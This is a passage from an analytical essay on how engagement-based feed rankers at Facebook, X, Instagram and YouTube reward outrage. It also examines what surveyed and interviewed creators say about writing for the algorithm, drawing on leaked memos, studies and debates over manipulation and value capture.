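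The complaint about selection is partly right, because someone who picks the most alarming memos out of millions can mislead people with genuine documents, just as a feed can with the reports of honest doctors. But selection mainly weakens claims about how Facebook usually behaved. One memo records that Zuckerberg had heard a proposal for reducing false and divisive posts and had made its launch depend on MSI. However the memos were chosen, that one is evidence of the knowledge that complicity requires.

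Facebook has changed its ranking many times since 2018, so the points from that year don't describe its feed today. By August 2020, Facebook already had a policy in force of limiting political content across the News Feed, according to an internal document that Gizmodo reported on.

### The profitable path

In March 2026 the BBC reported on further documents from the company, now called Meta, for its documentary *Inside the Rage Machine*. Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher there, had given the BBC dozens of them. According to the BBC's article, as republished by MyJoyOnline, one internal study described the algorithm as offering creators a "path that maximises profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing". The researchers wrote that the financial incentives Facebook's algorithms created did not seem to fit its mission of bringing people together.

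An image of the document in the same article gives a fuller version. Under a heading about incentives, the researchers wrote that an engagement-based algorithm tends to reward negativity. They expected some publishers to do the right thing anyway and others to do what was profitable. So Facebook's own staff thought the company made negativity more profitable and publishers chose whether to pursue it. The BBC doesn't say when the study was done or how many publishers made each choice, so the study is good evidence of what staff believed but poor evidence of how many creators changed what they did.

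Later versions of the story went beyond the documents. The researchers had warned that Facebook could "choose to be idle and keep feeding users fast-food", though only for so long. Mint's *TikTok and Meta's algorithm race compromised safety for engagement, say whistleblowers* presented this warning as a finding that Facebook had chosen to do so. The publicity for BBC Select's *Inside the Rage Machine* presents outrage and division as part of the business model, not a side effect. Meta told the BBC that "any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong". The study of incentives doesn't contradict that denial, because knowing about an unwanted effect is different from wanting it.

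A former Meta engineer, whom the BBC calls Tim, made a more serious accusation. His team had worked to reduce "borderline" material, which is harmful but legal, until Meta began to lose users' attention to TikTok. He said senior managers then told the team to allow more of it because the share price was down. Meta denied the whistleblowers' claims, and Tim's account is anonymous. If he is right, Meta increased the reach of such posts on purpose. The change he describes was to how Meta selected posts, so it would have spread existing posts further even if creators had written no new ones.

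Ruofan Ding, who helped build TikTok's recommender from 2020 to 2024, told the BBC that engineers paid little attention to what was in the videos. "To us, all the content is just an ID," he said. He compared his team to people who build a car's engine and trust another team to build the brakes. This is the problem of many hands inside one company. The engineers could see which videos held attention, but the safety staff who could see what was in them didn't control the formula.

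### Angry replies on X

For X, unlike Facebook, outsiders have compared what the ranker favours with what users say they value. Epstein and colleagues found that X's ranker tended to favour posts at odds with those values. They also recorded what participants liked, reposted and replied to during the next 24 hours. The table gives the average match between a person's own ranking of 19 basic values and the values in each group of posts, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order.

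| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposted by the user | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liked by the user | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replied to by the user | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Favoured by the ranker | −0.23 | −0.04 |

The ranker was most likely to promote posts that expressed tradition, conformity to rules and the security of society, and most likely to demote posts about caring for others and being dependable.

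Public accounts of the study make stronger claims than the paper. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper's table shows the opposite for likes and reposts, and only a faint tendency of that kind in Democrats' replies. In an article that Stuff republished, three of the researchers call X's heavy weight on replies the "smoking gun". Epstein and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, where replies make up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, or about 65 replies.

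The explanation also doesn't fully account for the result for Republicans. Their replies, likes and reposts all matched their values at least slightly, so a ranker that learned only from those would hardly favour posts that clash with them. Yet the ranker's match with Republicans' values was slightly negative. Its predictions may depend on viewing time or on what other users do, or the negative figure may be chance variation in the sample, since a repeat of the study gave a small positive one. Epstein suggested to the news site 404 Media that the parties might differ because X has more right-wing posts, or because Democrats are quicker to reply to posts they dislike.

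Better evidence for the role of replies comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, whose response to the study appears in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He wrote that the prediction of replies had been the main reason people saw rage bait, which is material posted to make people angry enough to react. He added that X knew angry replies were bringing users more of the same. According to Bier, X had fixed this a month earlier by multiplying the reply prediction by 15 for posts from friends, which cut rage bait to about a tenth.

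Bier's admission is credible because he was in a position to know and it reflects badly on X. His claim that the fix worked is less credible, because 404 Media cites no data for it and X gains from people believing it. The fix also doesn't change Cal's score. Suppose a friend of the typical user posts a photograph of her new dog, and the model predicts a 20% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and no chance of a share. Under the formula from the painkiller example, her post scores 0.50 and Cal's scores 1.08. The boost raises her score to 4.70 and moves her post to the top. But a user whose friends rarely post will still see Cal's post first, and a friend who likes to start fights gets the same boost as the one with the dog.

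Neither the study nor Bier's comment shows that creators on X wrote more provocatively because replies counted for so much. Epstein and colleagues analyzed the posts without studying what led creators to write them. X has records of what each author posted and how many replies each post got, so it could compare authors' posts from before and after the fix.

### Selling reach

Money can change who posts as well as what they write. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that many clickbait websites exist to earn money from advertising and spread contentious and enraging material because it gets clicks. The witness cited Channel3Now, a website that figured in the 2024 riots in Southport, England.

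Such a site could earn more from false articles than from accurate ones even if the ranker treated both alike, because false articles take less time to write. Suppose advertisers pay $5 for every 1,000 visits, and a checked article and an invented one about the painkiller each bring 4,000 visits, or $20. The checked article takes an eight-hour day to write, and the invented one takes ten minutes. A writer who checks facts earns $20 that day, while a writer who makes things up can produce 48 articles and earn $960. The gap would be wider if the invented articles also drew more clicks.

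That kind of income attracts people with no interest in medicine, so the mix of posts can get worse without any creator changing. The drug companies had a similar effect when they funded the cardiologists whose methods suited them.

A fault at Instagram in 2025 helps separate the ranker's part from the creators'. On February 26, users in many countries suddenly saw many videos of real people being hurt or killed. Meta apologised and said it had fixed an error that recommended videos it shouldn't have. Creators can't have changed their habits worldwide in a day, so the recommender caused the sudden increase. But it could show those videos only because people had posted them. CBS News found what it called a thriving grey-market economy on Instagram that runs on graphic violence, and it could still find such videos easily after Meta's fix.

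Meta could see which videos its recommender was pushing, but it would have a harder time tracing payments made elsewhere. A platform can't end the incentive by stopping its own payments to creators if advertising networks or other buyers pay for the same reach. How much of this material would disappear without the money is unknown. The witness and CBS News describe people who profit from it, but not what those people would post without the profit.

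### Whether audiences were looking for it

Platforms can reply that in all these cases people got what they wanted. Research on real users gives this some support, because they mostly reach extreme material by routes other than recommendations. Suppose creators on a video platform such as YouTube begin to post videos claiming that doctors hide the dangers of the painkiller. If many viewers already wanted such videos, the first few would attract large audiences through searches, subscriptions and outside links, and each later video would attract fewer new viewers. If the recommender created the interest, most views would come from recommendations and would drop when the company changed its ranking formula. A platform that records how each viewer arrived can tell these two patterns apart, although demand and recommendations can also reinforce each other.

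Likes and reposts on X fit people's values much better than replies do, but X chose to count replies most. The defence that the ranker serves demand therefore depends on which behaviour counts as demand.

People can also want something and wish they didn't. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommending what people actually want with recommending what they would ideally want. One example is a reader who is tempted by a sensational political opinion piece but would ideally read balanced reporting. The results suggest that she would be more likely to read the opinion piece if a service recommended it, and would enjoy it more than the balanced reporting. But she would also feel her time was less well spent, and would be less willing to pay for the service or come back to it.

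The demand for such material is real, so a company can truthfully say that it is serving that demand. That doesn't mean it has to, and users' stated opinions suggest that many would rather it didn't. Milli and colleagues cite a survey by Rathje and others in which American adults said that platforms amplify negative, emotional and hostile content but shouldn't. People may give such answers to look good, but the answers fit Milli and colleagues' finding that users liked the political tweets chosen by the ranker less than those in a newest-first feed.

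In the summer of 2018, Facebook's tests showed that the drop in comments had slowed, but its surveys showed that many users thought their feeds were getting worse. Zuckerberg's condition for changing the ranking in 2020 concerned the first measure, the interactions that the ranker had produced.

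## What creators say about writing for the algorithm

Researchers have surveyed and interviewed creators about why they wrote particular posts, because traffic figures and leaked memos rarely show this. Some creators have also written about their reasons unprompted.

### Keeping hateful comments for their reach

A ranker that counts comments may promote a post because of a hateful comment under it. That gives creators a reason to leave the insult up, or to answer it and start an argument. Shim and Jhaver (2026), in *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, asked 584 creators whether they see it this way and whether it affects what they do. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept only people who called themselves content creators and had posted in the past month.

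Each participant imagined receiving about 100 comments on a post, about ten of which subtly belittled their gender, race, religion or another part of their identity. Participants then rated three responses from 1 to 7 on how much each would protect them emotionally, improve their public image and get the algorithm to promote their content. They also said how likely they were to use each one.

Shim and Jhaver predicted that creators would expect the most reach from replying to comments, less from ignoring them, and the least from deleting them. The creators' answers supported all three comparisons, though the differences were small.

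| Average rating (4 is neutral) | Delete | Ignore | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional safety | 5.03 | 4.65 | 3.66 |
| Public image | 4.50 | 4.20 | 4.40 |
| Reach through the algorithm | 4.05 | 4.23 | 4.58 |

However, the reach that creators expected from a response didn't predict whether they would choose it. Creators were more likely to choose a response if they thought it would protect them or make them look good. For deleting and ignoring, expecting more reach made practically no difference. For replying, a one-point increase in expected reach was associated with a 0.11-point increase in likelihood, which could easily be chance. A one-point increase in expected benefit to their image was associated with a 0.37-point increase.

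This is evidence against the idea that creators will do anything for reach, but it is a special case. The comments attack the creator personally, so leaving them up hurts the creator in a way that strangers arguing about painkillers doesn't hurt Cal. Few people would like to admit, even in a survey, that they would keep racist comments to attract viewers. Shim and Jhaver also cite their own earlier work, which found that some creators thought the algorithm might favour toxic comments, and that these creators might tolerate them for that reason. An average over 584 people can hide a small group like that, which could still fill much of a feed if the creators who care most about reach also get the most of it.

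### Appeasing several algorithms

Creators sound much less free when they talk about their work as a whole. Ma and Kou (2022) interviewed 28 YouTubers for *I am not a YouTuber who can make whatever video I want*. The title quotes one of them, who added, "I have to keep appeasing algorithms." Ma and Kou describe this as coercion. The YouTubers also complained that it was hard to get YouTube to reconsider its decisions and that the company was indifferent to their labour.

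The plural "algorithms" matters because YouTube's software affects how many people see a video, manages creators' income and decides whether their videos break its rules. A YouTuber who makes a video milder by cutting a swear word to keep advertisers happy is appeasing an algorithm too. So a creator who talks of appeasing algorithms isn't necessarily writing frightening first lines.

Some of the pressure is about how much creators work. In *Who's Boss*, an article in the newsletter The Publish Press, the comedian Hasan Minhaj says that people like him avoided medicine and engineering so they wouldn't have to clock in and out, but now they do it for YouTube. "If you need to ask YouTube for a break—you've lost," he says.

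These complaints are compatible with Shim and Jhaver's results, because a creator can plan the whole week around the ranking and still delete an insult without thinking about reach.

In *Playing the visibility game*, Cotter (2019) studied what creators say to each other, which may be franker than what they tell a researcher. Between September 2017 and January 2018, she read discussions in closed Facebook groups for Instagram influencers, people who try to turn a large following into income. Members had from a few hundred to a few hundred thousand followers. They shared observations about how Instagram's ranking worked and argued about which tactics were worthwhile.

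Cotter found two main views among influencers. Some thought that influence came from building relationships with followers, and others thought it came from simulating those relationships. Suppose that two influencers each answer fifty comments a day, one to get to know her followers and the other because he thinks replies increase his reach. The ranker may record the same fifty replies for both. Cotter concludes that algorithms structure what people do without determining it, since influencers interpret the same rules through ideas they already had about authenticity and enterprise. That makes it hard for a creator to attribute all their choices to the algorithm, because others facing the same algorithm chose differently.

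### Who decides what counts as gaming

Companies often describe such tactics as "gaming the system". *From threat to opportunity* (Sax and Wang, 2025) defines this as strategically manipulating one's inputs to, or interactions with, an algorithmic system to try to get a better outcome than its design intended. The paper notes that people usually portray it as a threat to platforms. The term "gaming creator" covers different people, since Cal can say whatever gets reach without breaking any platform rule.

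On this definition, what counts as gaming depends on what the company intended. At a conference in 2018, officials from several European governments complained to a Facebook representative that their posts no longer reached people who had chosen to follow them. Nina Jankowicz, a writer on disinformation who was there, recalls in The Wayfinder's *The Algorithm Is Your Asshole Boyfriend* (2026) that the representative suggested starting a Facebook Group, because the new ranking favoured Groups. An official who took that advice would be using knowledge of the ranking to gain reach, with the company's approval. If the officials had agreed to comment on one another's posts for the same purpose, Facebook might well have called it cheating.

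Caitlin Petre, Brooke Erin Duffy and Emily Hund studied how Google, Facebook and Instagram treat people they accuse of gaming. Petre told Rutgers University, where she teaches, that the line between gaming and acting strategically is blurry, but that public discussion treats those on the wrong side of it as "cheaters". The researchers use the term "platform paternalism" for what they argue the companies do, which is draw the line to suit their own business while posing as neutral umpires. In *Why Google, Facebook and Instagram Are Being Hypocritical*, Petre told the trade publication AdExchanger that this pose of neutrality hides that platforms are profit-driven companies protecting their own interests. Cotter makes a similar objection and prefers the phrase "playing the visibility game", with Instagram as the game master who writes the rules.

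A rule that serves a company's interests can still be a good one. If someone buys 10,000 fake followers, the company loses reliable data and readers get a false idea of how many people trust that person, so both have a reason to want a rule against it. Petre and her colleagues make a stronger point about who gets to set these rules, arguing that such decisions should be made more democratically.

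The dispute also doesn't settle who manipulates readers. If ten pharmacists who post as carefully as Ana agree to like each other's posts, they are gaming the system, but a reader who sees one of these posts still gets good evidence about painkillers. Cal has no such arrangement. He gets his reach from real people's replies, which are exactly what the formula rewards. A company could therefore punish every case of gaming on its platform and leave Cal at the top of the feed.

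### A writer who adapts and what she won't do

Jankowicz also writes in her article that on March 5 she spent a few hours making an Instagram video in response to a congressional hearing where a congressman had brought up a conspiracy theory about her. She has just under 2,500 followers, and her videos usually get a few thousand views, but more than a week later this one had 788.

She says that to suit the algorithm she learned to edit video, bought lighting and microphones, tried whispery voice-overs and moving captions, and gave up evenings with her family to post reactions quickly. She also made what she calls "substanceless" videos, set to popular audio, to connect with followers. But she posts only what she firmly believes and can support with a source, and she doesn't write clickbait headlines or opening lines. When she asked AI tools to write opening lines, almost all of them were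 inaccurate and inflammatory.

Jankowicz is therefore an adapting creator like Ben, but she changes only the format and timing of what she says, while he also changes the line that readers see first. (Her own headline, which compares the algorithm to a bad boyfriend, is attention-grabbing, but the article argues for the comparison at length.) Her substanceless videos still probably meet Klenk's conditions for manipulation, because she made them for their effect on followers and not to show them reasons for anything. The harm seems slight, similar to that of baking cookies before a house viewing.

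Jankowicz doubts that Meta is suppressing her personally, though she thinks it may be suppressing her subject. One unpopular video can't establish either kind of suppression, because many other people posted that week and their videos competed with hers for attention.

### When the score replaces the aim

A creator who adapts to the algorithm may also come to want different things. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls one such change value capture. Someone whose values are rich and subtle, or becoming so, enters a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number. The simplified version then comes to dominate their decisions. For example, someone may start wearing a step counter to get healthier and end up walking on an injured foot to reach 10,000 steps.

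Someone who uses a number as a guide can drop it when it stops helping, so this isn't value capture. The difference shows only when the number conflicts with the original aim. Suppose 5,000 people see Ben's post if it has a plain first line, and 1,500 of them read as far as the evidence. With a frightening first line, 20,000 people see it and 1,200 reach the evidence. If Ben uses the frightening line because he assumes more viewers means more informed readers, the figures would correct his mistake. If he knows all four figures and still feels the 20,000 views were the greater success, the view count has replaced his aim.

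Value capture can turn a creator like Ben into one like Cal without him ever deciding to stop caring about the truth. It differs from the drift in Schüepp and colleagues' model, where an audience changes a creator's opinions. Ben may believe the same things about the painkiller as before but no longer care whether his readers understand it.

Jankowicz's account shows how this could begin. She wants to inform people, but she describes feeling satisfied when a video gets thousands of views and, when one fails, wondering whether she is too formal, too old or wearing the wrong amount of makeup. None of those questions is about whether viewers learned anything. But she can still state her aim separately from the view count, and she gives up views to keep her rules, so on Nguyen's view the count hasn't captured her values.

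### Whether the ranker manipulates creators

In *Performing the Platform*, a report for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, Holly Robbins (2021) argues that platforms lead users to manipulate themselves. She uses "self-manipulation" to mean changing one's posts and behaviour to suit the platform's goals, sometimes against one's own interests. She grants that people also write differently for a newspaper, a teacher or a boss. But she says those relationships have rules that people know, whereas a platform's rules are unclear and its users have no reliable way to complain.

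That is a serious complaint about power, but "manipulation" is often the wrong word for it. Suppose a YouTuber knows which videos earn money and makes them to pay the rent. Nobody has tricked her or bypassed her judgment. The company has put pressure on her, and the pressure works because she reasons correctly about her situation. Sponsors can also apply pressure. Jankowicz quotes the political creator Maria Comstock, who reported offers of $2,000 per video for left-leaning content and $36,000 for right-leaning content. A sponsor who offers eighteen times as much is openly giving a reason, even if one dislikes the result.

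On a strict reading of the indifference test, the ranker doesn't manipulate Ben into writing frightening lines, even if it is the reason he writes them. Klenk's account requires a manipulator to have a goal for the person influenced, and the formula in the painkiller example has none for Ben. Any effect on his next post is a by-product, just as a reader's false belief is.

LinkedIn's formula did have such a goal, because it was meant to keep authors posting. It didn't rank posts in order to show authors reasons to post, so on the indifference account LinkedIn's ranker manipulated them. A colleague's like is still some reason to post again, since it shows that somebody was interested. But ten likes are weaker evidence of a good post than they seem to an author who doesn't know that the ranker looked for people likely to react, partly to keep the author posting.

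Robbins cites press reports of a more troubling practice, in which Instagram holds back notifications of likes and then delivers many at once so that disappointed users react more strongly when they arrive. If these reports are right, Instagram manipulates the people who post, according to both the indifference and the bypassing accounts of manipulation, because it chooses the timing for its effect on them rather than to inform them.

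Jankowicz makes a similar charge about reach. She compares the algorithm to gambling, where unpredictable rewards keep people playing, and says platforms build this uncertainty into their business. The bypassing account would support her if the uncertainty persists partly because it keeps creators posting against their better judgment. But a feed would be unpredictable for creators even if no company wanted it to be, because audiences are fickle and other people's posts change every day. She would need evidence that a company could have made reach more predictable and chose not to because creators would otherwise post less.

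### How far to trust these accounts

Creators don't know how the ranking works, and their guesses are often wrong. *Content Creation within the Algorithmic Environment* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 articles on creators and algorithms. It describes creators' "folk theories", the informal explanations they build from experience, as less reliable than scientific knowledge. Some creators who call themselves experts in manipulating the algorithm are less effective than they think.

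Companies can also make creators doubt their own theories. Many Instagram creators believed in shadowbanning, the secret limiting of an account's reach. When Instagram denied doing this, creators began to doubt what they had seen, according to Liang and colleagues. But creators are sometimes right. *Platform governance at the margins*, by Duffy and Meisner, describes how the comedian Ziggi Tyler discovered that software linked to TikTok's Creator Marketplace was blocking the word "Black". TikTok publicly apologised.

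Creators' false beliefs about a ranker can still affect what they write. If Ben believes that the ranker rewards fear, he may write frightening lines on a platform that gives them no advantage. His interview would then be good evidence of why he wrote them, but not of how the ranker works, and the company couldn't change his behaviour by adjusting a weight he had already misjudged.

Like BuzzFeed and the Polish party, creators have a motive to blame the ranker. In *Tiered Governance and Demonetization*, Caplan and Gillespie examined videos in which YouTubers discussed losing advertising income. When YouTube's explanations were unclear, creators came up with their own, which some could use to accuse the company of political bias. Creators who post videos complaining about YouTube are also trying to get views. Participants in Shim and Jhaver's survey had the opposite incentive, because they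 could look better by denying that reach mattered to them. Interviews may therefore exaggerate the algorithm's influence, while surveys about people's own choices may understate it.

Finally, researchers mostly question people who are still creating. Shim and Jhaver required participants to have posted in the past month, and *Playing Google's Game* interviewed 12 popular educational YouTubers. Suppose that 100 people start posting about medicines, and half of them are willing to change their style for reach. Two years later, 30 of the willing and 10 of the unwilling remain. Someone who interviews those who remain will find that three quarters write for the algorithm, although the ranking changed nobody's willingness to do so. The interviews would also miss the 40 unwilling people who left, some of them perhaps because nobody saw their posts. The burnout figures that Jankowicz cites, 49% of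 newer creators and 74% of those with at least eight years' experience, also leave out people who burned out and quit.

Researchers could rely less on creators' memories by asking them to save each draft and note why they changed it. If Ben's first draft opened with the evidence and he added the frightening line after checking his view counts, the drafts would support his claim that he wrote the line for the ranker. They would help less once he had written this way for years, because he would already include the frightening line in his first draft.
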